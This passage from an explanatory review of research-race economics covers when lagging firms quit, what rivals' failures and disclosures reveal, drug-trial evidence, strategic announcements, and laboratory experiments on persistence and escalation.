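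Suppose a goal has a 50% chance of being feasible and that, if it is, each of two labs has a 20% chance of reaching it in any year. Each year without success multiplies the odds that the goal is feasible by 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, the chance that both labs would fail that year even at a feasible goal. After three years the odds have fallen from 1:1 to about 0.26:1, a probability of 21%. Someone who saw only one lab's failures would multiply the odds by 0.8 each year and put the probability at 34% after three years.

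| Years without success | Belief of someone who sees one lab | Belief of someone who sees both |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 44% | 39% |
| 3 | 34% | 21% |
| 5 | 25% | 10% |

Suppose the prize is 100, a year's research costs 5, and labs that succeed in the same year split the prize. A lone lab should continue as long as it sees at least a 25% chance that the goal is achievable, so it gives up after five years. Two labs that see each other's failures need a chance of about 28%, and both give up after three years. Competition shortens the search, but the two labs together make six attempts, compared with five by the lone lab.

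In other models, firms gradually reduce their effort. In Hussain's *A R&D Race with Dual Uncertainties*, a firm works at the pace it would choose if it were certain the goal was feasible, multiplied by the probability it assigns to the goal being feasible. These firms never stop completely, whereas those in Malueg and Tsutsui's model do. Hussain attributes the difference to a fixed cost that firms in Malueg and Tsutsui's model pay for as long as they stay in the race.

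More rivals make each firm work faster at first and more slowly later. Suppose firms initially see a 50% chance that the goal is reachable, interest is ignored, and each firm in a two-firm race would have a discovery rate of 0.2 a year if it were sure the goal was reachable. Hussain's formulas then imply that each firm in a four-firm race starts out working 29% faster than each firm in a two-firm race. But if no one succeeds, the four firms lose confidence sooner. Within two years each is working more slowly than a firm in the two-firm race would be, and after five years it is about 27% slower.

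Hussain offers cold fusion as an example. In 1989 two scientists at the University of Utah, Stanley Pons and Martin Fleischmann, announced that they had produced energy by nuclear fusion at room temperature. Laboratories rushed to repeat the experiment, most failed, and research fell to a low but steady level. The rush began with an apparent success, so the case is not purely one of learning from failure.

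### When results arrive late

Many experiments take years to produce a result. Klein, Marlats and Ménager (2026), in *Racing with a rearview mirror*, cite a median of 7.3 years between a drug's first human trial and its authorization. In their model, investors take turns making one attempt each. If results arrive immediately, the investors put in all they have until their shared belief reaches a threshold, then stop for good.

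Delay raises the threshold, because a later prize is worth less. With a prize of 100, a discovery rate of 0.2 and research costs of 5 a year, the threshold is 25% if results are immediate. With a delay of 7.3 years and an interest rate of 5%, it rises to 36%.

Delay also means that someone else's attempt may already be on course to succeed. Suppose investors are 60% confident that the goal is feasible and that, if it is, there is a 50% chance that an attempt already under way will reach it. A new attempt can pay off only if the goal is feasible and all the earlier attempts fail. The chance of that is 30%, below the threshold of 36%, so nobody invests. If the earlier attempts then fail, confidence in the goal drops to 43%, but a new attempt becomes worthwhile because nobody is ahead any more and 43% is above the threshold.

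The investor who goes ahead is therefore more pessimistic than those who stayed out. Klein and colleagues show that, if the delay is long enough, periods of shrinking investment alternate with periods of none, so when every competitor stops at once, they have not necessarily all given up on the goal. Klein and colleagues illustrate the choice with Didier Queloz, who joined the search for planets around other stars as a doctoral student in 1992. A decade of fruitless searching was discouraging, but it had also discouraged many competitors. Queloz and his supervisor, Michel Mayor, announced their discovery in 1995 and received a Nobel Prize for it in 2019.

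### Why a rival's success can encourage the laggard

In Choi's model, a rival's breakthrough is partly good news for the laggard. Hussain calls the result a reversal of ε-preemption because the laggard speeds up.

The two-stage race described earlier shows when this can happen. Suppose first-stage research costs 5 a year and the firms now doubt whether anyone can pass the first stage. A firm that expects its rival to keep going should quit once it puts the chance that the stage can be passed at about 48%. If the rival passes the stage just before then, the firm falls behind but learns that the stage can be passed, and the value of its position rises from almost nothing to 3.7. If first-stage research costs 8 a year, the news does not help, because a firm that falls behind quits anyway.

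A defeat can also reveal what the rival thinks of the prize. *Fighting for Lemons* (Beccuti and Möller, 2020) models a best-of-three contest in which the prize may be worthless, and a worthless prize has much the same effect as an impossible goal. Each player privately receives a good or bad signal about the prize. A bad signal proves that the prize is worthless, so a player who gets one makes no effort. The players see who wins each battle, but not how hard the other tried.

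A player who tried hard in the first battle and lost can infer that the other player also tried hard, and therefore had a good signal about the prize. The winner cannot tell whether its rival was trying or had already given up, so the loser ends up more optimistic about the prize than the winner.

Suppose the prize is equally likely to be worth 100 or nothing, and that a worthless prize produces a bad signal half the time. After the first battle, the loser values the prize at 80 on average and the winner at 57. The table compares their efforts in the second battle with their efforts if both good signals were public.

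| Second battle | Signals public | Signals private |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's effort | 11.3 | 9.3 |
| Laggard's effort | 3.8 | 4.3 |
| Laggard's chance of drawing level | 25% | 32% |

The laggard still works less than half as hard as the leader. The encouragement effect outweighs the discouragement effect only when luck matters a lot. With these numbers, the laggard works harder than the leader if doubling one's effort raises the odds of winning a battle by less than about 26%. The published version of *Fighting for Lemons* (Möller and Beccuti, 2025) adds that such laggards can prolong a contest.

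This argument holds only if the loser does not know how hard its rival tried or what the rival had learned about the prize. A company that already knows its rival's budget and market research learns nothing more about the prize from losing a round.

### What a rival's exit reveals

When a rival quits, the remaining competitors face less competition, but they may also have to consider what the rival has learned. *Trials and Terminations* (Krieger, 2021) separates these effects according to whether the rival's project and the competitor's own share a market, a technology or both.

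As an illustration, suppose a firm's drug has a 30% chance of working and would then earn 100, and finishing the trials would cost 20. The project is worth continuing, since its expected earnings are 30. A rival's failure could change them in three ways:

- If the rival was treating the same disease by a different method, the firm's chance is still 30%, but success would now earn, say, 130. Expected earnings rise to 39.
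- If the rival was using the same method on another disease, the firm's chance might fall to 24%. Expected earnings fall to 24, and the firm continues.
- If both the disease and the method were the same, the failure says more about the firm's own drug. Its chance might fall to 15%, so that expected earnings are 19.5 even with the larger market, and the firm quits.

Adding the first two effects would wrongly predict that the project had become more valuable in the third case, by 3 (9 minus 6).

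A rival may also quit without saying why. *Competitive experimentation with private information* (Moscarini and Squintani, 2010) studies two firms that each have private evidence about how promising a project is. Each sees only whether the other is still in the race. As long as the rival stays, a firm can assume the rival's evidence is at least good enough to justify staying. When the rival quits, the firm learns that this evidence was only just good enough, and may realize that it should have quit earlier itself. Moscarini and Squintani call this the survivor's curse.

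An example using their formulas shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the prize is 100 and research costs 15 a year, so a firm should stay in the race while it expects a discovery rate above 0.15 a year. Both firms start with an average estimate of 0.2. Each has also run a private pilot test, which took firm A 3 years and firm B 3.5. A faster pilot suggests an easier project.

- If the firms shared their results, both would quit after four and a quarter years of racing.
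- Because they do not, B stays for about 5.0 years and then quits.
- A had planned to stay for 5.3 years. Just before B left, A's estimate was 0.154. B's exit reveals the slow pilot, the estimate drops to 0.140, and A quits at once.

Both firms have raced for about nine months too long, each because the other was still racing. A firm with weak evidence may also make the opposite mistake, quitting too early and then seeing its rival carry on, which suggests that the rival had more promising evidence. Moscarini and Squintani call this the quitter's curse. Germany's wartime decision not to pursue an atomic bomb at full scale, while the United States pressed ahead, may be an example.

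A rival's persistence is good news for a firm in this race, unlike in a war of attrition, where the most determined player eventually wins. Either firm could make the discovery at any moment, and the rival's persistence suggests that there is something to discover. *Strategic Experimentation with Asymmetric Information* (Dong, 2018) finds a similar effect when one player knows more than the other: the informed player's continued effort encourages the uninformed one. Firms that know this have a reason to hide or exaggerate their progress.

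Moscarini and Squintani suggest a way to detect the survivor's curse. If all the evidence were public, firms with different costs would almost always quit at different times. Firms that quit together despite different costs may have been relying on one another's confidence. Moscarini and Squintani mention the "fifth generation" computer projects that Japan, the United States, Britain and the European Community started in the 1980s and abandoned in the early 1990s. But everyone could see that the few machines these projects produced sold badly, so public evidence alone could explain the joint exit.

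### Evidence from drug trials

Drug development is an unusually good test because companies have to register their trials and usually announce when they end a project. Krieger followed 10,639 projects, each for one drug and one disease, that entered phase II trials between 1997 and 2014. Phase II is usually the first serious test of whether a drug works. About a third of projects get past it, and about one in six leads to an approved drug.

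Krieger counted two drugs as sharing a technology if they acted on the same biological target in the same way, for example by blocking the same receptor. The rival failures occurred in phase II or phase III trials, when no drug using the same approach for the same disease had yet reached the market.

Krieger measured how often firms ended a project in the two quarters after a rival's failure. The study uses a difference-in-differences design, which compares changes among projects that received this news with changes among projects that had not. The comparison projects targeted the same disease and had been in phase II for equally long. The estimates also account for differences between calendar years.

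| Rival project that failed | Change in the firm's own exit rate |
|---|---|
| Any rival | No significant change |
| Same technology, any disease | Up 23% |
| Same technology, same disease | Up 109% |
| Same technology, different disease | Up 17% |
| Different technology, same disease | No significant change |

Krieger reports 23%, but converting the underlying estimate the same way as the others would give about 32%. The effect disappears when all rival failures are counted together because most of them involved a different technology.

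On average, what firms learned from a rival's failure outweighed the benefit of having one fewer competitor. But most firms continued their projects. Firms ended an average of 1.2% of projects per quarter, so even a 109% increase after the most relevant kind of failure means that only about 5% of projects would end in the following six months. Some projects stop without an announcement. When Krieger also counted projects that never reported further progress, the average rose to 4% per quarter, and the pattern of responses was similar.

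The response depended on the firm's situation:

- **Number of competitors.** When few firms were working on a disease, the failure of a rival with a different technology made the others more likely to continue. Losing one rival of two matters more than losing one of twenty.
- **Stage of development.** Projects in phase III did not respond to failures in phase II. Their developers already had better evidence of their own.
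- **Other projects using the same technology.** When a same-technology project for another disease failed, exits rose by more than 80% among firms with few other such projects to learn from. Among firms with many, they rose by between 7% and 16%, depending on the statistical controls. These firms could wait for more results. After a failure in the same disease, the number of other projects made no significant difference.

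The main threat to Krieger's conclusion is that similar drugs may fail for the same reason. If blocking a certain receptor does not help patients, two firms may discover this in their own trials within months of each other. It would then look as if one had reacted to the other.

Krieger checked whether a shared cause could explain the effect. Exits did not rise in the three quarters before a rival's announcement, though they might have if bad results had been emerging everywhere at once. The effect was about as large among projects only six or eight quarters into phase II, most of which would not yet have had final results because the typical trial lasts about ten quarters. It also remained when Krieger left out projects close to the end of their own trials. These checks make it unlikely that a shared cause explains the whole effect, but they do not exclude it completely, because independent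 boards review interim results and can stop a trial early.

Some firms have cited evidence against a shared approach when ending their own projects. In 2018 Incyte announced that its cancer drug epacadostat had failed. NewLink Genetics then stopped a melanoma trial of a similar drug, citing a competitor's failure. Bristol-Myers Squibb closed three trials of another such drug, which it had obtained in a $1.25 billion acquisition, citing emerging data on the same biological mechanism.

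Firms closed 2,550 projects, and Krieger estimates that without this learning they would have closed 129 fewer and kept others going longer. In all, the learning shifted more than $2 billion of research spending.

Firms may not learn much from a rival's failure unless they know why it happened. In *Information Disclosure and Peer Innovation*, Hsu, Lee and colleagues (2024) studied a 2007 American law that required companies to publish detailed clinical trial results. Firms became about 5% more likely to suspend a project afterwards. The increase was larger for diseases that companies had studied more than universities had. Medical journals had already pushed university researchers to register their trials, so the law revealed less new information about the diseases those researchers studied.

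Before the law, Hsu and colleagues found, firms were less likely to suspend a project when more of their rivals had done so, as one would expect if they mainly saw less competition. The apparent conflict with Krieger's results, which include data from those years, may arise because Hsu and colleagues grouped rivals by disease alone. Most rivals working on the same disease probably used a different technology, and Krieger also found that failures by such rivals could encourage firms to continue, at least in less crowded markets.

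None of this shows that the firms that quit made the right choice. *Rival Signals and Project Selection*, another study of drug development, found that information from rivals helped firms choose more successful drugs only once they had resolved enough of the uncertainty. Some of the firms that reacted in phase II may therefore have abandoned drugs that would have worked.

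## Can a leader make rivals quit by showing its progress?

In many race models, a leader benefits when a laggard learns how far behind it is, because the laggard quits or eases off. Most of these models assume that both sides see each other's progress. Real companies do much of their research in secret, so a leader that wants its rivals to know about a breakthrough has to tell them, and they have to believe it.

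### What makes a claim of progress believable?

A leader's announcement tells a laggard something only if a competitor that was not ahead would have found it hard or impossible to make the same claim. This is the central idea of signalling theory, which the economist Michael Spence developed in the 1970s.

Economists use the term "cheap talk" for claims that cost nothing to make and that nobody can check, such as a company's statement that its research is going well. A costly signal is an action that only a real leader can afford, such as building a factory for a product that is almost ready. Verifiable proof is evidence that a firm cannot produce unless it has made the progress it claims. *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race* (Kocourek, 2021) gives the examples of audited drug trials, Samsung's video of a working folding phone and SpaceX's rocket launches. A firm has no similar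 way to prove that it has not made a breakthrough.

Suppose a laggard sees a 30% chance that its rival has made a breakthrough, and will quit only if it becomes at least 60% sure. Its exit would be worth 20 to the rival. A true announcement is free, but a firm that makes a false one later pays a penalty. What the announcement achieves depends on that penalty:

- If there is no penalty, every firm without a breakthrough would announce one if anybody might believe it. The laggard therefore ignores announcements.
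- If the penalty is more than 20, no firm bluffs, and the laggard quits whenever it hears an announcement.
- If the penalty is 5, a firm without a breakthrough bluffs 29% of the time. This makes 40% of announcements false, and the laggard quits after a quarter of them.
- If the penalty is 15, firms bluff just as often, but the laggard quits after three-quarters of announcements.

In the last two cases, the laggard quits just often enough for a bluff to break even. A higher penalty for bluffing therefore makes the laggard quit more often after an announcement, so a leader with a real breakthrough benefits from strict rules against false claims.

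Software companies have often announced products long before selling them, and critics call a product "vaporware" if it is late or never appears. Gill (2004), in *Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results*, cites a survey of 123 important software products that companies announced between 1985 and 1995. Of these, 60% launched at least six months after they were announced, and 22% at least a year after. Microsoft's competitors complained that it sometimes announced software it had not yet developed, but long delays do not prove that the companies in the survey were bluffing.

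In one model, a firm can deter a rival by announcing an early launch date, because the date suggests that the firm's development costs are low. The announcement is credible because antitrust authorities penalize firms that miss their dates.

### Proof can encourage a rival

Even if a laggard believes the leader's proof of progress, it may not be discouraged. The proof shows the laggard that it is behind, but may also show that the goal is feasible, and the details may help it catch up. *The Effects of Disclosure Regulation of an Innovative Firm* describes part of this trade-off for a firm that has found a cheaper way to make its product. Learning how efficient the firm has become discourages its competitor, but being able to copy some of the method encourages it.

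Kocourek's model removes both of these drawbacks. Two firms race through two stages, and both know from the start that each stage is feasible. A firm that has passed the first stage can prove it without revealing any technical knowledge. Proving it can still backfire, because the effect depends on how far the rival has got.

Suppose two firms are racing, their progress is public, the interest rate is 5%, and each firm takes nearly six years on average to pass the first stage while they are level. If one firm passes first, the other cuts its effort by 29%. When the second firm also passes, the first increases its effort by 48% because the race is now close.

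When progress is private, a firm that reveals a breakthrough does not know which of these responses it will provoke. It also gives up an informational advantage, because its rival learns where the firm stands but can keep its own progress secret. Kocourek shows that a firm never reveals a breakthrough after its rival has done so. By then the rival has also passed the first stage, so the news would not discourage it.

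Whether a firm will be the first to reveal its progress depends on how hard the research is, which Kocourek measures as the interest rate times the cost of effort, divided by the value of the patent. In the numerical solutions, firms never reveal their progress if this number is below about 0.11, because the rival will probably catch up soon. Above about 0.17, they reveal it at once. At an interest rate of 5%, the lower limit corresponds very roughly to a first stage that takes each firm six or seven years on average, and the upper limit to one that takes ten. Between the limits, each firm would like its rival to know about its progress but would rather the rival revealed first, so both delay.

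Drug companies appear to disclose less after their rivals have disclosed. *Do Firms Respond to Peer Disclosures?*, which covers 5,035 American clinical trials between 2007 and 2014, found that firms were less likely to publish their results if other firms had already published results on the same condition. *Information Disclosure and Competitive Dynamics* found that the approval of a competitor's drug made a firm 13% less likely to report its own trial results. Neither paper directly tests Kocourek's prediction, since many of the unpublished results were probably failures.

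### Why a leader may hide its best results

In Gill's model, a laggard wants to know whether the leader will continue. The leader has finished the first stage and knows how good its result is. It then decides whether to pay for development and whether to disclose the result. Disclosure has a small cost, such as the $120 a page that one journal charged companies to publish their findings. A leader about to abandon the project would not pay even that, so disclosure is a credible sign that it will continue.

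Suppose each firm's first-stage result is equally likely to score anywhere from 0 to 100, and development costs 60. The finished product is equally likely to be worth any amount between the firm's score and 100. If both firms develop a product, competition reduces each firm's earnings to 80% of its product's value. If the leader discloses its result, a rival with a lower score can close half the gap.

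A laggard would continue with a score of 20 or more if it knew the leader had quit, but would need 50 or more if it knew the leader was continuing. If the leader discloses nothing, the laggard doesn't know whether the leader has quit, and in equilibrium it continues with a score of 33 or more. The leader quits if its own score is below 33. The table shows the leader's choice for three higher scores.

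| Leader's score | Chance the laggard continues if the leader is silent | Chance it continues if the leader discloses | Leader's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 67% | 50% | Disclose |
| 60 | 67% | 60% | Disclose |
| 90 | 67% | 90% | Stay silent |

A leader with a score above 67 stays silent because disclosing its result would help the laggard too much. The laggard can't tell from silence how the leader is doing, since half of silent leaders have quit and the other half have excellent results. A leader with a middling result therefore discloses it to show that it has not quit. A leader with a score between 33 and 38 continues only because disclosure may drive the laggard out.

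Whether the leader discloses its results depends on how much knowledge leaks to the laggard. If that knowledge let the laggard close only a third of the gap, the leader would disclose every result worth developing, including the best.

Whether showing progress makes a rival quit also depends on how much each firm would earn if they shared the market. If each would get only 40% of what its product was worth, any laggard that was sure the leader would continue would quit, however much the laggard had learned. The leader could then disclose its results safely. But there is also an equilibrium in which the leader discloses nothing and the laggard still quits, because 80% of leaders would continue. The published version, Gill (2008), also finds that a leader with low development costs can deter its rival without disclosing anything.

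Boeing may have disclosed details of its 7E7 airliner, later the 787 Dreamliner, to show a rival that it was committed to the project. In January 2003 it announced an official designation for the aircraft, which it said signalled its commitment to build it. Over the following months Boeing released technical details, including its choice of composite materials. It planned to have the aircraft in service in 2008, but this did not happen until 2011. The disclosures also reached airlines, suppliers and investors, so Gill offers the case only as a possible attempt to deter a rival.

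### Why a leader may hide a late success

Gill and Kocourek assume that both firms know the research can succeed. If firms are unsure, proof of a leader's progress may persuade a rival to continue when it was about to quit. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (Song and Zhao, 2018) studies a two-stage race in which the first stage may be impossible. A firm that completes the first stage can disclose its solution for a reward, but its rival can then use the solution to compete for the final prize. In equilibrium, firms disclose early successes and hide later ones, and a firm that has not succeeded by a certain date quits.

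In one example, the first stage has an 80% chance of being feasible. If it is, each firm's discovery rate is 1 a year. The solution is worth 100, the final product is worth another 20, and first-stage research costs 80 a year. A firm that solves the first stage within about five weeks discloses the solution. If it succeeds later, it hides the solution and works on the final product alone. If it has not succeeded after about 15 weeks, it quits.

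A firm that discloses before its rival has succeeded expects 110, which is 100 for the solution plus an even chance at the final prize of 20. If it hides the solution and wins alone, it gets 120. But if the rival also solves the first stage, the firm expects only 60, half the total. Hiding is therefore the better choice only if the chance that the rival will succeed before it quits or the firm finishes the product is less than one in six. This happens about ten weeks before the rival's quitting date.

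If research costs 20 a year instead of 80, firms are willing to search for about 18 months. They disclose anything they find in the first 16 months, and the period of secrecy still lasts about ten weeks.

In Choi's model, the laggard always learns of its rival's breakthrough, but in Song and Zhao's model, the leader can hide it. They find that the leader announces early breakthroughs and hides late ones. A laggard near its quitting date is discouraged partly by its own failures and partly by the suspicion that its rival has secretly succeeded. *Strategic R and D success announcements* (1995) had already found the same pattern in a race where firms were also unsure what kind of rival they faced.

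The prediction depends on what a leader gains by disclosing. In Song and Zhao's model, the first firm to disclose collects a reward that it might otherwise have to share. Without that reward, a leader would have less reason to disclose even an early success. Firms also cannot see each other quit, so a leader that hides a success cannot be sure when it is safe to reveal it.

### How drug companies respond to rivals' progress

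Trial registers let drug companies see when a competitor moves a drug forward. A 2024 study in the *Journal of Accounting Research* found that when a rival disclosed that it had started an early-phase trial, companies invested less in the same therapeutic area if the rival was strong and more if it was weak. Either announcement may be a sign that the area is promising, but a strong rival is more likely to take the market. But companies do not choose their trials at random, so strong firms may have entered areas that others already had reasons to leave.

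Positive trial results can also have opposite effects on different competitors. In *Disclosure and the Pace of Drug Development*, Cunningham, Ederer and colleagues estimated how rivals' phase II results affected the probability that a firm would start its own phase II trial. The table gives the change in that probability, in percentage points, when the number of successes or failures rises by one standard deviation, a measure of how much that number typically varies.

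| Rivals' phase II results | Drugs that work in the same way | Drugs in the same therapeutic class |
|---|---|---|
| More successes | +1.65 | −1.08 |
| More failures | −1.17 | +1.86 |

Firms seem to learn from rivals' drugs that work like their own and to treat drugs that work differently mainly as competition. Krieger found a similar pattern in how firms respond to rivals' failures. A company that publishes a good result may therefore deter competitors with different technologies but attract imitators.

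*Rival Signals and Project Selection* followed 9,041 projects at the 15 largest drug companies between 1999 and 2016. It found that companies were more likely to take a drug into human trials when rivals had related projects in late-stage development.

Cambridge Judge Business School's *Drug trials* (2023), a summary of the study, reports that companies also responded to rivals' projects that had not yet completed phase II, even though these projects did not predict whether the company's own drug would win approval. A rival's success in phase II predicted approval only if the rival's drug targeted the same condition, not just another condition in the same therapeutic area.

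Rivals that expect more information may also wait for it. In 2017 American regulators tightened the rules on reporting trial results. Cunningham and colleagues found that companies then reported 78% of phase II trials within two years of completion, up from 68%. Most of the increase came from unsuccessful trials, for which the figure rose from 60% to 75%. Before the change, companies were already reporting 85% of successful trials within two years.

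Development slowed after the rule changed. The median phase II trial took about 900 days to complete, up from about 700. The share of phase I trials that led to another trial within a year fell from nearly 70% to below 50%. These comparisons alone cannot rule out other causes, such as rising costs. But Cunningham and colleagues also found that, after the change, companies were less likely to start a phase II trial when many related trials had finished but not yet reported results. They did not find this pattern before the change. This suggests that some companies were waiting to learn from their rivals.

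### Telling rivals that it is "hopeless"

At an event in Delhi in June 2023, Rajan Anandan, an investor and former head of Google's business in India, asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, how a small Indian team with $10 million could build a foundation model. Foundation models are large, general-purpose AI models on which others can base their products. Altman replied that it was "totally hopeless" to compete with OpenAI at training them, but that it was Anandan's job to try anyway.

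Altman's remark was poor evidence that OpenAI was ahead. He gave up nothing by making it, and a company that feared new competitors would have had at least as much reason to make it as one that did not. GPT-4 was better evidence because rivals could test it for themselves. OpenAI had released it three months earlier, and it was the company's strongest model at the time.

Anandan replied that Indian entrepreneurs intended to try. C. P. Gurnani, then head of the Indian technology company Tech Mahindra, wrote "challenge accepted". Altman said that people had taken his remark out of context, since the question was about competing with only $10 million.

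Tech Mahindra released a small language model for Hindi and its dialects in 2024. In February 2026 Sarvam AI, a company founded a few weeks after Altman's visit, presented two models it had trained from scratch. The larger had 105 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Both models focused on Indian languages, and neither matched the strongest American models.

None of this shows that Altman's remark deterred or provoked anyone. Nobody knows what Indian developers would have done without it, or how many decided not to compete. Those that went ahead had other reasons, including government subsidies for computing power and demand for models that worked well in Indian languages. Sarvam did not disprove Altman's narrower claim about a team with $10 million either, because it had raised about $41 million by the end of 2023, some of it from Anandan's firm.

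## What do people do in experiments when they are losing?

People who fall behind in experiments usually keep competing for longer than models of quitting predict. They tend to give up only when the gap is wide or continuing is expensive. Experimenters can tell players exactly how far apart they are and what each move costs, then check whether losing players stop when the models predict they will.

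### Patent races in the laboratory

In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, Kassab and Xie (2025) ran 470 two-player races with 94 participants in Montreal. The first player to reach 16 points won 20 units of experimental money, worth C$5. In each round, a player could invest nothing, buy one point for 0.2 units, or sprint by buying two points for 0.8 units. If both invested, each received an extra point. Losers still paid their costs. Participants took home C$29.48 on average from a two-hour session of ten races, including C$10 for turning up.

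The game follows the step-by-step race of Fudenberg and colleagues, so a player two or more points behind should stop immediately, and the leader should then buy one point a round. The table shows what trailing players did.

| Points behind | Invested nothing | Bought one point | Sprinted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 21% | 18% | 61% |
| Three | 33% | 21% | 47% |
| Four | 53% | 16% | 31% |

The discouragement effect appeared, but it set in gradually. On a scale from 0 to 2, average effort was about 1.7 when players were level, 1.5 for leaders and 0.9 for followers. Players who were five or more points behind invested nothing about 94% of the time.

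Much of the followers' sprinting was probably a mistake. Two rounds of sprinting cost 1.6 units. In equilibrium, drawing level was worth only about 5 to 8 units, because level players spend heavily and share the prize, so a follower would need a 20% to 30% chance of catching up to justify sprinting for two rounds. But leaders who were two points ahead sprinted 73% of the time, and a follower cannot close the gap in a round when both players sprint. Players who started a race ahead won about 95% of the time.

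Participants seemed to learn this. Half of the sessions began with long races and half with short ones. From the first half of a session to the second, followers' average effort fell from 1.10 to 0.95 in sessions that began with long races, and from 0.97 to 0.59 in those that began with short ones.

In *Racing with uncertainty: A patent race experiment*, Zizzo (2002) tested the Harris and Vickers model and found less sign of discouragement. Leaders did not invest more than followers, except perhaps followers who were a long way behind. The model predicts that a widening gap will leave the leader racing almost alone, but this did not happen. Players who were level invested more near the finish, but players in general invested more as they progressed, so this may have had little to do with rivalry.

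Progress in Zizzo's race depended partly on luck, whereas in Kassab and Xie's race the players' investments alone determined the outcome. A trailing player may stay hopeful more easily if luck could still close the gap, although the Harris and Vickers model already allows for luck.

Kassab and Xie also describe an experiment in which Philippe Aghion and colleagues varied how fiercely firms competed in the market for the finished product. Fiercer competition led players who were level to invest more in research and players who were behind to invest less.

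### Why losing players rarely quit

A player who is certain to lose has no financial reason to continue. In *Feedback and Incentives*, Eriksson, Poulsen and Villeval (2009) tested whether such players stop. They asked 208 students in Lyon to add up sets of four two-digit numbers for 20 minutes. Of these, 120 competed in pairs for a single prize of €17, and the other 88 earned 10 cents for each correct answer. Some students saw their partner's score throughout, some saw it once after ten minutes, and the rest did not see it while they worked. Each desk had a newspaper, which students could stop to read whenever they liked.

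Most of the contests were effectively decided by half-time. Of the 38 competitors who were behind at that point and could see the score, 36 went on to lose. Only one of them stopped early, about six minutes before the end.

The losers' work did get worse, however. Those who saw the score throughout got 20% of their answers wrong, compared with 12% for losers who could not see it. They also gave slightly fewer answers, 77 instead of 83 on average, but this difference could easily be due to chance, so the number of answers alone gives little evidence of discouragement.

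The extra mistakes probably did not come from losing hope of the prize. Students who earned 10 cents per answer were not competing for a prize, yet the lower scorer in each pair also made more mistakes when the scores were visible (19% instead of 12%). Eriksson and colleagues suggest that the comparison caused stress. The students who were ahead did not make more mistakes, which suggests that the scoreboard was not just a distraction.

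The losers may have carried on because they did not want to look or feel like quitters. They also had little to gain by stopping, since they would only have spent a few minutes reading a newspaper instead.

Fershtman and Gneezy (2011), in *The Tradeoff Between Performance and Quitting in High Power Tournaments*, studied a more tiring task. They had 15- and 16-year-old boys at four schools in the Tel Aviv area run 60 metres, first alone and then, in most cases, against a classmate. Winners received either nothing, three coloured pens worth about $2, or a little over $10 in cash.

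When the boys ran side by side for the cash prize, the loser stopped before the finish in 11 of 29 races. When they ran for the pens or for no prize, this happened in 2 of 118 races. Another 68 boys competed for the cash by running separately and comparing times afterwards, and none of them stopped. So the effort of running for a large prize did not make boys quit unless they could also see that they were losing.

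The size of the prize should not matter to a boy who is sure he will not get it. Fershtman and Gneezy's explanation is that a larger prize makes both boys run harder, so finishing takes more effort, while the embarrassment of stopping stays the same. If a boy is willing to spend up to 5 units of effort to avoid that embarrassment, he finishes when the rest of the race takes 3 units and stops when it takes 8. The experiment did not test this explanation directly, and 29 races is a small sample.

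Four of the 11 boys who stopped had been faster than their opponent in the first run. Their stopping also helped the winners relax. Winners whose opponent stopped beat their own earlier time by 0.05 seconds on average, compared with 0.22 seconds for winners whose opponent finished.

The cash had the opposite effect before the start. No boy refused to run for the cash, but one boy declined to run in 9 of the 118 races with a small prize or none. A bigger prize can therefore bring more competitors into a race and also cause more of them to quit once they fall behind.

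Low-ability competitors may give up before they fall behind. Müller and Schotter (2010), in *Workaholics and Dropouts in Organizations*, ran contests among people of differing ability. People with low ability made little or no effort, and people with high ability worked harder than was good for them, whereas the theory predicts that effort rises smoothly with ability.

The two errors roughly cancelled out, so average effort was consistent with the theory. Suppose a weak player should spend 30 and a strong one 70. If they spend 5 and 95 instead, the average is still 50, although the weak player has nearly given up. A government or industry body that tracks only total research spending could miss this.

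### When past choices keep people in

People may also persist because they chose the losing course themselves. The psychologist Barry Staw called this escalation of commitment and demonstrated it in a 1976 experiment. In the experiment, 240 business students played an executive with $10 million of imaginary research money to give to one of a company's two divisions. The students then learned how that division had performed and divided another $20 million between the two.

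In Staw's experiment, students who had chosen which division of a company to fund, and then saw it do badly, gave it about $13 million on average in the next round. Students whose choice had turned out well, or who had inherited the choice from a predecessor, gave the chosen division between $8 million and $10 million. A failing project can deserve more money, for instance if it failed because it had too little, but such reasons applied equally to students who had inherited the failure, and they gave less. Staw concluded that people invest more to justify their earlier decision. If so, evidence of being behind should have more effect on a competitor's new leader than on the one who started the race.

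Competitors can also escalate without wishing to justify themselves. In the dollar auction, which the economist Martin Shubik described in 1971, an auctioneer sells a dollar to the highest bidder, but the second-highest bidder also has to pay their bid. Suppose two people take turns raising the bid by 5 cents. The table shows what the bidder who is behind could gain or lose, in cents.

| Own bid | Rival's bid | Result of stopping | Result of raising if the rival then stops |
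|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 50 | −45 | +45 |
| 95 | 100 | −95 | −5 |
| 195 | 200 | −195 | −105 |

At every stage, raising leaves the bidder 90 cents better off than stopping if the rival then stops. If the rival carries on, the bidder can stop on the next turn and lose only 10 cents more. Raising is therefore worthwhile whenever the rival has more than a 10% chance of stopping, even when the bids are far above a dollar. Earlier bids don't affect this choice, just as money already spent doesn't affect the rule for staying or quitting.

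In one equilibrium of the dollar auction, each bidder has a 10% chance of stopping at each turn. If the opening bid is 5 cents, the two bidders pay a combined 95 cents on average. The bidding passes a dollar in about one auction in eight, and the combined payments reach $3 or more in about one in 24. Shubik reported that totals of $3 to $5 were not uncommon, which suggests that people stop less readily than in this equilibrium. But he was describing informal play, and he recommended holding the auction at a party.

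Escalation should not happen if both bidders know how much the other can spend. Barry O'Neill, a political scientist, solved this version in 1986. Suppose each bidder has $2.50 and stops when raising would bring no gain:

- A bidder who has already bid $1.55 would pay another 95 cents to jump to $2.50 and win the dollar. Nobody can then bid higher, so a rival who is well behind should give up once someone reaches $1.55.
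- A bidder who has already bid 60 cents would, for the same reason, pay another 95 cents to jump to $1.55.
- An opening bid of 60 cents should therefore end the auction at once, because the rival can foresee the rest.

The same logic lets a player in a safe position drive out its rival in Harris and Vickers's 1985 model. It works only if each bidder knows the other's limit and trusts the other to reason this way. A bidder who is unsure of the rival's limit has a reason to raise once more to see whether the rival quits.

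### Does being slightly behind make people try harder?

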